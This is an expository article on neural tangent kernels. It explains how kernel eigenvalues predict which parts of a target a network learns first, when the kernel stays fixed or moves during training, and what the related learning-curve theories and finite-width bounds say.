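# Kernel eigenmodes and feature learning: when an eigendecomposition predicts what a neural network learns first

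## Neural networks as kernels: the terms needed

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs come close to some target function. Targets usually have several parts, such as a slow trend with a fast ripple on top, or an effect of one input variable plus a weaker joint effect of two. A network rarely learns all the parts at the same speed. Can we predict from the network, before training begins, which part it will learn first?

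*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) showed that a network under gradient training changes its outputs according to a kernel, a function that measures how strongly a change in the output at one input carries over to another. An eigendecomposition splits the kernel into separate patterns, called eigenmodes, each with a number called its eigenvalue. If the kernel stays fixed during training, the network learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues first. But the kernel depends on the weights, so it can change as the network trains. When it changes a lot, calling the eigendecomposition "uninformative" can mean at least three different things.

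### A kernel computed by hand

A kernel $K(x,x')$ takes two inputs and returns a similarity score that doesn't depend on their order. Every kernel is equivalent to using some rule to turn each input into a list of numbers, multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and adding up the products. Kernel methods predict the output at a new input by combining the known outputs at the training inputs, with weights computed from these scores. A person usually chooses the kernel, but a neural network defines its own.

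Its list of numbers is the gradient, with one entry per weight: how much does the output at $x$ change when that weight moves a little? For a network $f(x;\theta)$ with weights $\theta_p$, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) is

$$K(x,x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p}.$$

If the outputs at two inputs depend on the weights in the same way, a training step that raises one output also raises the other. If $K(x,x')=0$, a small training step on one input leaves the output at the other almost unchanged.

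"NTK" refers to several objects in the literature. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) uses it for the average of this sum over random starting weights, which is the kernel of an infinitely wide network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the sum at the starting weights. The *empirical NTK* is the sum computed from a finite network's actual weights at a stated moment. It is called the *initial kernel* before training and the *trained kernel* after training.

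The smallest useful example is a single neuron with two input coordinates,

$$f(x) = a\,\max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2),$$

which has three weights. Where the bracket is positive, the gradient is $(w\cdot x,\; a x_1,\; a x_2)$, so

$$K(x,x') = (w\cdot x)(w\cdot x') + a^2\, x\cdot x'.$$

In *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, Halverson (2026) derives the version for a hidden layer of many neurons, which averages one such term per neuron.

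Now take two inputs, $A=(1,0)$ and $B=(0,1)$, and set all three weights to 1. The gradient at $A$ is $(1,1,0)$ and at $B$ it is $(1,0,1)$. Each has inner product 2 with itself, and the two have inner product 1 with each other:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal 1 comes entirely from the shared output weight $a$. A small training step on $A$ alone also moves the output at $B$, by half as much as it moves the output at $A$.

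### The residual equation

The residual $e$ is the network's current output minus the target. On a dataset, it is a list with one entry $e_i = f(x_i)-y_i$ per training input. We use the squared loss $L=\tfrac12\sum_i e_i^2$.

Gradient descent lowers $L$ in discrete steps. Gradient flow is its limit for very small steps, where training becomes a differential equation in time. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) notes that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a sample of the data at each step, reaches the same equation in that limit under suitable conditions. Three lines then give the motion of the residual:

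$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla_\theta L = -\sum_j e_j\,\nabla_\theta f(x_j)$$

$$\frac{de_i}{dt} = \nabla_\theta f(x_i)\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sum_j K(x_i,x_j)\,e_j$$

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -K(t)\,e$$

The first line defines gradient flow. The second follows from the chain rule, since the targets are fixed. The third rewrites the second using $K(t)$, the matrix of empirical NTK values on the training inputs at time $t$.

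The derivation does not depend on width, the number of neurons in a hidden layer, or assume that $K$ stays constant. Arora and colleagues state the equation as a lemma for any network, and only afterwards let the width grow without limit so that $K(t)$ stops changing. Even the neuron with three weights obeys $de/dt=-K(t)e$ exactly. A special limit is needed only to replace $K(t)$ by $K(0)$.

The equation does depend on assumptions about the training procedure. Finite steps make it approximate, and an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each weight's step separately, changes it. With a loss other than the squared one, the slope of the loss with respect to the output replaces $e$ on the right-hand side. The derivation above sums the loss over the $N$ data points, while Jacot and colleagues average it, which divides every eigenvalue by $N$ but keeps their order. The output at an input $x$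 outside the training set follows the same rule, $df(x)/dt = -\sum_j K(x,x_j)\,e_j$, so the kernel also governs how the network's outputs change on unseen data.

### Eigenvectors on a small dataset

An eigenvector of $K$ is a list of values, one per data point, that multiplication by $K$ only rescales. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The matrix above sends $(1,1)$ to $(3,3)$ and leaves $(1,-1)$ unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. The first eigenvector has the same value at both inputs, and the second has opposite values. The eigenvectors can be chosen to be perpendicular because $K$ is symmetric, and no eigenvalue is negative because the entries of $K$ are inner products.

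Suppose the target is 4 at $A$ and 2 at $B$. The neuron starts with output 1 at both, so the residual is $(-3,-1)$, which splits into

$$(-3,-1) = -2\,(1,1) \;-\; 1\,(1,-1).$$

According to the residual equation, the common part of the error initially shrinks at a relative rate of 3 and the difference part at a relative rate of 1. The loss falls at rate $e\cdot Ke = 26$, of which the common part contributes 24. Had $K$ stayed fixed, the neuron would have learned the overall level well before the gap between $A$ and $B$. Theorists call this tendency to fit large-eigenvalue components first *spectral bias*. The next section gives the closed-form solution for a fixed kernel. *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025), which studies networks that particle physicists fit to the contents of the proton, describes eigenvectors with large eigenvalues as learnable features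 and those with eigenvalue zero as directions in which the output never changes.

That reading holds as long as the kernel does. Let gradient flow run to the end on this target. The quantity $w_1^2+w_2^2-a^2$ never changes along the way, which pins down where the weights finish: $a=2$ and $w=(2,1)$. The trained kernel is

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 2\\ 2 & 5\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue 9 for $(2,1)$ and eigenvalue 4 for $(1,-2)$.

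The kernel changed in three ways. Its trace, the sum of its eigenvalues, grew from 4 to 13. Growth alone does little harm to a forecast, since, as Jacot and colleagues point out, multiplying the kernel by a factor is the same as multiplying the learning rate by it. The ratio between the eigenvalues also fell from 3 to 2.25, which would bring the relative learning speeds closer together. Finally, the eigenvectors turned, so the old patterns no longer evolve separately. The trained kernel sends $(1,1)$ to $(10,7)$, which means an error in the common level now disturbs the difference as well. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) summarises the kernel during training by its trace and by an effective rank, which measures how evenly the eigenvalues are spread. Both are useful, but neither would change if the eigenvectors turned while the eigenvalues stayed the same.

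### Eigenfunctions over a data distribution

An eigenvector exists only on the dataset that produced it. For statements about a task as a whole, theorists use eigenfunctions, which have a value at every possible input. Given a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs, a function $\phi$ is an eigenfunction of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal D}\big[K(x,x')\,\phi(x')\big] = \lambda\,\phi(x) \quad\text{for every } x.$$

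The average over $\mathcal D$ replaces the matrix product. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) gives this definition and the corresponding formula for the target function $f^*$, whose coefficient on $\phi_i$ is the average of $\phi_i(x)f^*(x)$ over the data. The term *eigenmode* covers both eigenvectors and eigenfunctions.

The two notions coincide when $\mathcal D$ is the uniform distribution over the $N$ training points, as in Jacot and colleagues' work. They are also close, at least for the leading modes, when the dataset is a large sample from $\mathcal D$. On a small sample they can differ a lot, so a theorem about eigenfunctions may not describe the computed eigenvectors.

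Eigenmodes depend on both the kernel and the data distribution. When $A$ and $B$ are equally frequent, the leading eigenfunction of the neuron's initial kernel takes equal values at the two inputs. If $A$ appears twice as often as $B$, the values at $A$ and $B$ are in the ratio 1 to 0.73, even though no weight has changed. Differences between the eigenmodes of two networks on different datasets can therefore come from the data as well as the networks.

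*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) also applies an eigenvector to new inputs, scoring an input $x$ by $\sum_i \psi(x_i)K(x_i,x)$, where $\psi(x_i)$ is the eigenvector's entry at data point $x_i$. For the neuron at its starting weights, and inputs with positive coordinates, the "same" pattern $(1,1)$ gives the function $3(x_1+x_2)$, and the "opposite" pattern $(1,-1)$ gives $x_1-x_2$.

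For a network with $C$ outputs, the NTK gives a $C\times C$ matrix for each pair of inputs, but an ordinary eigendecomposition needs a single square matrix. Lin either keeps one output at a time or stacks all the outputs into one matrix with $NC$ rows, and sometimes restricts the sum over weights to a single layer. These choices can give different leading eigenmodes for the same network at the same moment, so a trained model has several possible eigendecompositions.

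### Lazy and feature-learning training

In the *lazy* regime, or kernel regime, the weights move so little that the kernel stays nearly constant, even though the outputs change enough to fit the data. Large width or a large output scale (a constant that multiplies the network's output) can cause this. In the *feature-learning* regime, or rich regime, the hidden representations change substantially and the kernel changes with them.

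*Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) distinguishes lazy training from feature learning by comparing how the NTK and the loss change. Training is lazy if the NTK stays invariant while the loss drops by a sizeable amount, and the network learns features if the NTK changes on the same timescale as the loss. A kernel that changes only after the network has fit the data would not affect a prediction of the order of learning. A network can also switch regimes during training. In *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties*, the kernels evolve first and later settle into a lazy phase.

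Simon and colleagues call the definition of feature learning "much debated" and report agreement only that, at minimum, the network's hidden activations on a given input must change from their initial values. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) defines feature learning as a change in the kernel, and describes this definition as precise but of "limited interpretability". A change in the kernel need not reveal what the network has learned to detect. The kernel definition is the natural one for questions about learning order because $K(t)$ appears in the residual equation.

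### Three things "uninformative" can mean

The residual equation is exact at every moment, so the current eigenmodes give the current rates of learning. Predictions can fail only when we use the eigenmodes at one moment to draw conclusions about other moments or about the network's features.

The simplest criticism is that the *initial eigenmodes do not predict the order of learning*. This can be tested by computing the initial kernel, splitting the target along its eigenmodes, recording the expected order and then training the network. A part counts as learned when its share of the residual has shrunk to some small fraction of its starting size; otherwise, a part that started out tiny would seem to have been learned early. A change in the kernel during training does not by itself show that the predicted order is wrong. In the one-neuron example, the leading eigenvector turned by about 18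 degrees, and the common-level error even overshot zero and came back, which cannot happen with a fixed kernel. Yet at every moment after the start, that error had shrunk by a larger fraction than the difference error, as expected from the initial kernel. Theory and experiment are needed to determine how closely larger networks follow their initial order.

Another objection is that the trained kernel's eigenmodes describe the result without explaining it. The neuron's trained kernel has $(2,1)$ as its leading eigenvector, which is the same direction as the target $(4,2)$. On these two inputs the neuron's leading eigenvector always points along $w$, and its output is $a$ times $w$, so whatever the neuron has learned to output is its top eigenmode. Finding the target there after training therefore adds nothing to what the outputs already showed. During training, however, a kernel that has turned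 towards the target speeds up the remaining learning, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds that such a kernel can let a network learn from fewer examples when the initial kernel fits the task badly. The charge of circularity therefore applies most strongly to the final kernel, and less to kernels from partway through training, which might show a direction before the outputs do.

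Finally, *the eigenmodes may not be readable by people*. "Sum" and "difference" are easy to read, but an eigenvector on a thousand sentences is a thousand numbers, which may not correspond to anything a person would name. Lin asks whether the leading eigenvectors match features that someone specified independently, such as whether a passage contains a certain part of speech. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) turns the eigenvectors into images and looks for patterns that match human expectations. Readability is separate from prediction. A kernel could perfectly forecast the order of learning through eigenmodes that nobody can interpret, and a trained kernel could have clear eigenmodes that were absent when training began.

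## When the kernel is fixed: how its eigenvalues set the order of learning

If the kernel never changes, the initial eigenmodes predict the order of learning exactly. The residual equation $de/dt=-Ke$ splits into a separate equation for each mode, and the error in each mode decays exponentially at a rate equal to its eigenvalue.

### One exponential per mode

Let $v_i$ be an eigenvector of $K$ with length one and eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and let $c_i = v_i\cdot e$ be the amount of residual along it. Taking the inner product of both sides of the residual equation with $v_i$ gives

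$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = -v_i\cdot Ke = -\lambda_i c_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c_i(t)=c_i(0)\,e^{-\lambda_i t}.$$

This step works only because a fixed kernel's eigenvectors never turn.

A component falls to 1% of its starting size after a time of $\ln(100)/\lambda_i$, or about $4.6/\lambda_i$. With eigenvalue 1 that takes 4.6 units of time, and with eigenvalue 0.01 it takes 460. By the time the fast component has shrunk by 99%, the slow one has shrunk by less than 5%. If both start at the same size, the loss drops by a little over half in the first 4.6 units, and the rest takes about a hundred times as long to remove.

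The target sets only the starting amounts $c_i(0)$. Changing it leaves every mode's rate the same, so the kernel and the inputs determine the order in which the modes are learned.

Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the error component $c_i$ by $1-\eta\lambda_i$ at each step. The step size must stay below $2/\lambda_{\max}$, or the leading component grows. With eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 and $\eta=1$, the leading component vanishes in one step, while the other takes 459 steps to fall below 1% of its starting value. The slowdown depends on the ratio of the eigenvalues, because scaling both up would require reducing $\eta$ by the same factor.

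### The infinite-width limit and the final function

Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays fixed in the limit of infinite width. Their result covers fully connected networks with a smooth nonlinearity, independent Gaussian starting weights, and layers scaled by one over the square root of the width. As the hidden layers widen, the initial kernel approaches a function that depends on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights, but not on the particular random draw. In the limit, the kernel stays at that function over any fixed stretch of training on the squared loss.

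Training to the end under a fixed kernel gives a function with an explicit formula. Write $k(x)$ for the list of kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs, $y$ for the targets, $f_0$ for the network's initial function, and $f_0(X)$ for its values on the training inputs. Then

$$f_\infty(x) = k(x)^\top K^{-1}y \;+\; \big[f_0(x) - k(x)^\top K^{-1} f_0(X)\big].$$

The first term is ordinary kernel regression. The bracket is what remains of the random starting function. It equals zero on every training input, and it averages to zero over random starts.

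If we freeze the previous section's neuron's kernel at its starting weights and keep the targets of 4 at $A=(1,0)$ and 2 at $B=(0,1)$, the formula gives $4x_1+2x_2$ at inputs with positive coordinates. The neuron whose kernel moved learned the same function on those inputs, but the two differ elsewhere. At $(1,-1.5)$, the frozen version outputs 0 because the starting weights put that input on the neuron's inactive side. The neuron whose kernel moved outputs 1 because its weights turned, which moved the boundary and put the input on the active side.

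Jacot and colleagues also tested the exponential rates on 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They approximated the limiting kernel with a network of width 10,000 and found leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The top mode was almost constant across the images, so a wide network should correct errors in the overall level of its output about 42 times faster than errors along the second mode. They then chose a target that differed from the starting function only along the second mode. In the infinite-width limit, this difference shrinks exponentially along a straight line at rate 0.00108. Networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 all strayed from the line, but wider networks strayed less. The narrow networks also converged faster than in the limit, perhaps because their kernels grew during training.

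The exponential solution also gives a reason to stop training early. At that point, the network has fitted the modes with large eigenvalues but barely fitted the rest, which often contain mostly noise.

### Why the leading modes are usually smooth

Nothing so far says what the modes look like. On symmetric data, the symmetry alone determines them.

Take inputs spread evenly around a circle, and a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights. Rotating two inputs together doesn't change the infinite-width kernel, which therefore depends only on the angle $u$ between them. Write it as $\kappa(u)$. Averaging it against a wave of frequency $k$ returns the same wave, rescaled:

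$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta'}\big[\kappa(\theta-\theta')\cos(k\theta')\big] = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\kappa(u)\cos(ku)\big]\,\cos(k\theta).$$

So every wave is an eigenfunction, and its eigenvalue measures how much of that frequency the kernel contains. On a higher-dimensional sphere, the same argument gives spherical harmonics, which are polynomials in the input coordinates sorted by degree. A kernel that varies gently with angle contains little of the high frequencies, so the network learns the low frequencies first.

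*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) derives the eigenvalues for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which apply $\max(0,\cdot)$ to their input. Only the hidden layer is trained. A bias term is a trainable constant that each neuron adds to its input. The kernel has a kink at angle zero, and the frequency content of a function with a kink falls off as $1/k^2$ at frequency $k$. The time to learn a wave of frequency $k$ therefore grows as $k^2$. The paper's formulas give the following learning times, relative to frequency 1 in the same network.

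| Frequency | With bias terms | Without bias terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 20 | never |
| 4 | 30 | 16 |
| 14 | 431 | 238 |

Without bias terms, the kernel's eigenvalue is zero for every odd frequency from 3 upwards, so the network cannot represent those frequencies and never learns them. Basri and colleagues gave such a network 51 points from a wave of frequency 3 and trained the output layer. The network fit every point using even frequencies but was badly wrong between the points. In many spectra, low frequencies are learned first, but the order depends on the eigenvalues, so a network can learn frequency 4 and never learn frequency 3.

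To test the rates, Basri and colleagues trained networks on one wave at a time and counted the epochs (passes through the data) until the error fell to 5% of its original value. With bias terms, the count grew as $k^{1.94}$ for both the shallow network and a network with five hidden layers, and as $k^{2.11}$ for one with ten hidden layers and skip connections. These exponents are close to the predicted 2, even for the deep networks, which the theory doesn't cover. Their best-known picture confirms the order of learning but is weaker evidence about rates. It shows a network fitting a sum of frequencies 4 and 14, which captured the frequency-4 wave after 50 epochs and the whole function after about 22,000, or 440 times as many. The eigenvalues for those two frequencies differ by a factor of only about 15.

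Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, studied the same network with both layers training and inputs on a sphere in $p$ dimensions. The eigenvalues for degree $k$ fall as $k^{-p}$, which agrees with the square law on the circle, where $p=2$. They also found that without bias terms, the eigenvalues at odd degrees from 3 upwards are zero. The $k^{-p}$ rate comes from training the hidden layer. If only the output layer trains, the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as $k^{-p-2}$, so learning times rise much more steeply with degree, even though the eigenfunctions are the same.

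A preference for smooth functions can help when the data alone do not determine the answer. Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*, trained small networks on a symmetry condition from theoretical physics that infinitely many functions satisfy, plus a known value at one point. In case after case, the networks came within a few percent of the physically correct function, which the researchers attribute to spectral bias. The networks had two or three hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons and were trained with the Adam optimiser, so the result shows a preference for smooth functions but does not test the fixed-kernel rates.

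### How many samples each mode needs

The exponentials describe how a network fits its training points. Whether it has learned a mode over the whole input distribution also depends on the number of training points. In a parallel theory of this dependence, the same eigenvalues set the order in which modes are learned.

The setting is kernel ridge regression, $\hat f(x)=k(x)^\top(K+\delta I)^{-1}y$. The ridge $\delta\ge 0$ penalises complicated fits, and $\delta=0$ gives back the regression term of the formula above. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, measure success by *learnability*. For a target of unit size, this is the average over inputs of the target times the learned function. If the target is a single eigenmode, learnability lies between 0 (nothing learned) and 1 (fully learned). Averaged over random training sets of $n$ points, it is approximately

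$$\mathcal L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa},\qquad\text{where } \kappa \text{ solves}\qquad n=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}+\frac{\delta}{\kappa}.$$

All modes share the same threshold $\kappa$, which falls as $n$ grows. Modes with eigenvalues well above $\kappa$ are learned, and those with eigenvalues well below it are not.

With no ridge, the learnabilities add up to $n$. This is an exact theorem for any single training set on which the kernel matrix is invertible. Kernel regression then projects the target onto an $n$-dimensional space of functions, and the total learnability equals the dimension of that space. The formula for each mode is approximate because it treats the kernel's features as independent Gaussian variables. *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization* (Simon, 2021), a plain-language account, describes the modes as "locked in a zero-sum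 competition". Raising one eigenvalue helps that mode and can only hurt the others.

The table below illustrates this competition for a made-up kernel with 111 modes and no ridge. Each entry is the learnability of a single mode in the group.

| Modes | Eigenvalue of each | $n=10$ | $n=50$ | $n=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.89 |

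Ten samples are not enough to learn the ten leading modes fully, because about 5.5 of the 10 units of learnability go to the hundred weak modes, which get about a twentieth of a unit each.

The test error follows from the same fractions. If $v_i$ now stands for the target's coefficient on mode $i$, then without noise

$$\text{error}=\frac{n}{n-\sum_j\mathcal L_j^2}\,\sum_i(1-\mathcal L_i)^2v_i^2 .$$

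Suppose the whole target lies in one of the weak modes. At $n=10$ the formula gives an error 1.17 times that of a model that always predicts zero, because the regression fits the ten points with stronger modes that happen to agree with the weak one there. Simon and colleagues show that for a target in any mode whose eigenvalue falls below a threshold, which they compute from the spectrum, a small number of samples gives a higher error than no samples.

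Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, had reached equivalent equations for the error in each mode by a different route. They also analyzed data on a sphere in a high dimension $d$, where there are roughly $d^k/k!$ spherical harmonics of degree $k$, each with an eigenvalue of about $k!/d^k$. Learning then happens in stages: with a number of samples proportional to $d^\ell$, the regression has learned every degree below $\ell$, is partway through degree $\ell$, and has made no progress on higher degrees. For a Gaussian kernel on 20-dimensional data, they saw the error drop sharply near 20 samples and again near 210, which are the numbers of modes of degree 1 and degree 2. A large ridge made the drops less sharp.

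Both groups checked the equations against networks trained by gradient descent. Bordelon and colleagues used a network with 10,000 hidden neurons on 30-dimensional inputs, a deeper one with 500 neurons per layer, and a network trained on up to 8,000 MNIST images. The predicted error curves matched those of the trained networks. Simon and colleagues found good agreement at width 500, and in one experiment at widths as low as 20. These are small problems with fully connected networks, where a fixed kernel is most likely to work. Simon and colleagues left larger tests to later work, partly because the kernels take a lot of computation.

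The threshold $\kappa$ also connects the order in which modes are learned over training time with the order in which they are learned as data grows. Stopping gradient flow early acts much like adding a ridge, with an effective training time of $\tau=n/\delta$. Simon and colleagues show that when the eigenvalues fall off as a power law, $\kappa$ is about $1/\tau$ early in training and later levels off at a value set by the number of samples. A mode is learned once $\kappa$ falls below its eigenvalue, so learning is limited by whichever is scarcer, time or data. This would explain why Nakkiran and colleagues found in 2020 that networks trained on different amounts of data have almost the same test error early in training and diverge only later. Simon and colleagues reproduced the pattern with an 18-layer image network and got similar curves from kernel regression. The two experiments used different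 image sets, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

A fixed ordering can also make a simple target impractical to learn. The parity of $d$ bits is whether an odd or even number of them are 1. For any kernel that depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, as the kernels of fully connected networks do, parity has the smallest eigenvalue in a group of at least $2^{d-1}$ modes (for odd $d$). The budget then limits its learnability to $n/2^{d-1}$. With 31 bits, cutting the error to a quarter of its starting value takes more than 500 million samples.

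### Readable modes on real data

Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and for most datasets the only way to find the eigenmodes is to build a large kernel matrix and decompose it numerically. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) propose a formula instead, the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a solution).

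It starts from the principal components of the data, which are the uncorrelated directions along which the inputs vary. Let $\gamma_i$ be the variance along direction $i$, and let $z_i$ be the input's coordinate in that direction, rescaled to have variance 1. Choose a whole-number power $\alpha_i\ge 0$ for each direction. The ansatz says that this choice gives one mode, with

$$\lambda_\alpha = c_{|\alpha|}\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i},\qquad \phi_\alpha(x)=\prod_i h_{\alpha_i}(z_i),\qquad |\alpha|=\sum_i\alpha_i .$$

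Here $h_0=1$, $h_1(z)=z$, $h_2(z)=(z^2-1)/\sqrt2,\dots$ are the Hermite polynomials, which are mutually uncorrelated when $z$ is Gaussian. On inputs of typical length, the kernel is a power series in the inner product $x\cdot x'$, and $c_\ell/\ell!$ is the coefficient of $(x\cdot x')^\ell$.

A single Gaussian input $x$ with variance $\gamma$ shows where the formula comes from. When the data are narrow compared with the kernel, each term of the series is much smaller than the one before. The constant term dominates, so the leading mode is a constant with eigenvalue about $c_0$. The next mode is $x$, with eigenvalue $c_1\gamma$. The function $x^2$ overlaps with the constant, and removing the overlap leaves $x^2-\gamma$. This is $h_2$ up to scale, and its eigenvalue is $c_2\gamma^2$. Higher powers work the same way.

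The formula gives the function and eigenvalue of each mode. For example, with two directions of variances 0.1 and 0.005 and a kernel with every $c_\ell=1$, the regression learns the constant first, then $z_1$ (eigenvalue 0.1), the square of $z_1$ (0.01), $z_2$ (0.005), the cube of $z_1$ (0.001) and the product $z_1z_2$ (0.0005). It learns a curve along the high-variance direction before a straight line along the low-variance one, so the degree of a function alone doesn't predict when it is learned.

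The eigenvectors can still be hard to interpret. The ansatz matches eigenfunctions only up to mixing among modes with similar eigenvalues, so a computed eigenvector may blend several named polynomials. On images, $z_1$ is itself a pattern over all the pixels, which someone still has to interpret.

Karkada and colleagues prove the ansatz for Gaussian data in two limits, one for very wide Gaussian kernels and one for kernels whose coefficients $c_\ell$ fall off very fast. For anything else they treat it as a claim that experiments can refute. They list three conditions and show that breaking any one of them usually spoils the match:

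- The coefficients must fall fast enough that each degree has much smaller eigenvalues than the one before.
- For kernels that are not smooth when the two inputs coincide, including the NTK of a ReLU network, the data must vary along many directions, so that most inputs have about the same length.
- The data must be roughly Gaussian along each principal direction.

Because of the last condition, the ansatz works better on complicated images than on simple ones, and agreement gets worse from CIFAR photographs to SVHN (photographs of house numbers) to MNIST to tabular data. For ReLU networks, the coefficients $c_\ell$ eventually grow so quickly that the predicted eigenvalues rise again at high degree, so Karkada and colleagues cut the series off, usually somewhere between degree 5 and 10.

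Under those conditions, the predictions are good. The researchers computed kernel eigenvalues and eigenfunctions for four pairs of kernel and image dataset, and both agreed with the formula. They then used the predicted modes in the learnability equations to predict full curves of test error against sample size on CIFAR-5m (a much larger version of CIFAR-10), SVHN and ImageNet. The targets included single Hermite polynomials and the datasets' real labels, reduced to two classes. For polynomials on ImageNet, the equations correctly predicted both the number of samples needed to halve the error and how that number scales. The predictions used only the covariance of the images and an estimate of how the target splits into polynomials.

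Real images are not exactly Gaussian, so the Hermite polynomials overlap slightly and a naive estimate counts part of the target more than once. Karkada and colleagues removed the overlaps one polynomial at a time, starting from the lowest degree. They also report that networks in the feature-learning regime, where the kernel changes during training, learn these polynomials in the predicted order. Other researchers sort the parts of a target by Fourier frequency in the input space, which may give a different order on data like these.

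### How closely a finite network follows

The exact rates hold for infinite width and infinite data. Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks in the Kernel Regime*, bound how far a network with finitely many neurons and samples can deviate from them. They compare the network's residual at time $t$ with an ideal residual, in which the component along each eigenfunction has been multiplied by $e^{-\lambda_i t}$. Both residuals are defined on the whole input space, so the comparison includes unseen inputs.

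Fix a stopping time $T$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a width of $T^4/\varepsilon^2$ and a sample of $T^2/\varepsilon^2$ points are enough. With high probability, the mean squared gap between the two residuals then stays below $t^2\varepsilon$ at every time $t$ up to $T$. Within the top $k$ modes there is a tighter bound,

$$\left(\frac{1-e^{-\lambda_k t}}{\lambda_k}\right)^2\varepsilon ,$$

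which never exceeds $\varepsilon/\lambda_k^2$. The guarantee is therefore strongest for the leading modes.

The result holds for deep networks with fully connected, convolutional or residual layers. Width and sample size can grow in proportion, whereas many earlier proofs needed the width to grow as a high power of the number of samples. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes ReLU, and the target must be bounded. The depth must stay constant as the width grows, and training must follow gradient flow. The network's output must also start at exactly zero, which Bowman and Montúfar arrange by subtracting the outputs of two initially identical copies of the network that then train freely. They doubt that this condition is essential.

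The width and sample size needed for the guarantee rise steeply as the eigenvalues shrink. Learning the top $k$ modes takes a time of about $1/\lambda_k$, and over that time the theorem requires a width of order $\lambda_k^{-8}/\varepsilon^2$ and a sample of order $\lambda_k^{-6}/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the eigenvalue multiplies the required width by 256 and the sample by 64. These are sufficient conditions, and real networks may follow the kernel with far smaller widths and samples. Bowman and Montúfar computed kernel spectra for a small convolutional network on MNIST and a shallow one on CIFAR-10, and found a few large eigenvalues followed by a long tail of small ones. For spectra like these, the theorem gives a lot of information about the first few modes and very little about the tail.

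It also does not cover training after $T$. Bowman and Montúfar point to compelling evidence that the kernel adapts to the target later in training, but their framework does not cover this adaptation.

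## Why the kernel moves, and when it does not

If a network's kernel stays fixed during training, we can predict exactly from it the order in which the network learns. But the kernel is made of products of gradients with respect to the weights, so it changes when the weights move far or when the gradients change quickly as the weights move. Some networks fit their targets without either happening. Great width, the usual explanation, is one cause, but the scale of the network's output is a more basic one.

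### Output scale

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, start from a single small gradient step. They compare the fraction by which the step lowers the loss with the fraction by which it changes the gradients. For the squared loss, training is lazy when

$$\rho = \|e\|\,\frac{\|D^2 f\|}{\|Df\|^2} \ll 1 .$$

Here $\|e\|$ is the size of the initial residual, $\|Df\|$ measures how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights, and $\|D^2f\|$ measures how fast that response changes as the weights move. The largest eigenvalue of the NTK is $\|Df\|^2$.

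The earlier neuron with three weights has a residual $(-3,-1)$ of size $\sqrt{10}$, a largest eigenvalue of 3, and $\|D^2f\| = 1$. So $\rho$ is about 1.05, and the neuron is not lazy.

Now amplify whatever the neuron learns by a constant $\alpha$, while leaving its starting output alone:

$$f_\alpha(x) = f(x;\theta_0) + \alpha\,\big[f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta_0)\big].$$

The initial residual is unchanged. Both derivatives grow by a factor of $\alpha$, which multiplies the numerator of $\rho$ by $\alpha$ and the denominator by $\alpha^2$, so $\rho$ falls as $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha=100$, the network's output before scaling has to change by only a hundredth of the initial residual. Dividing the loss by $\alpha^2$ keeps the speed of learning comparable. The table shows the result of training to the end in each case.

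| $\alpha$ | $\rho$ | Distance the weights travel | Turn of the leading eigenvector | Final ratio of eigenvalues (3 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.41 | 18° | 2.25 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.8° | 2.78 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.6° | 2.97 |

All three neurons fit both targets exactly. Only the last one has a kernel that someone could treat as fixed.

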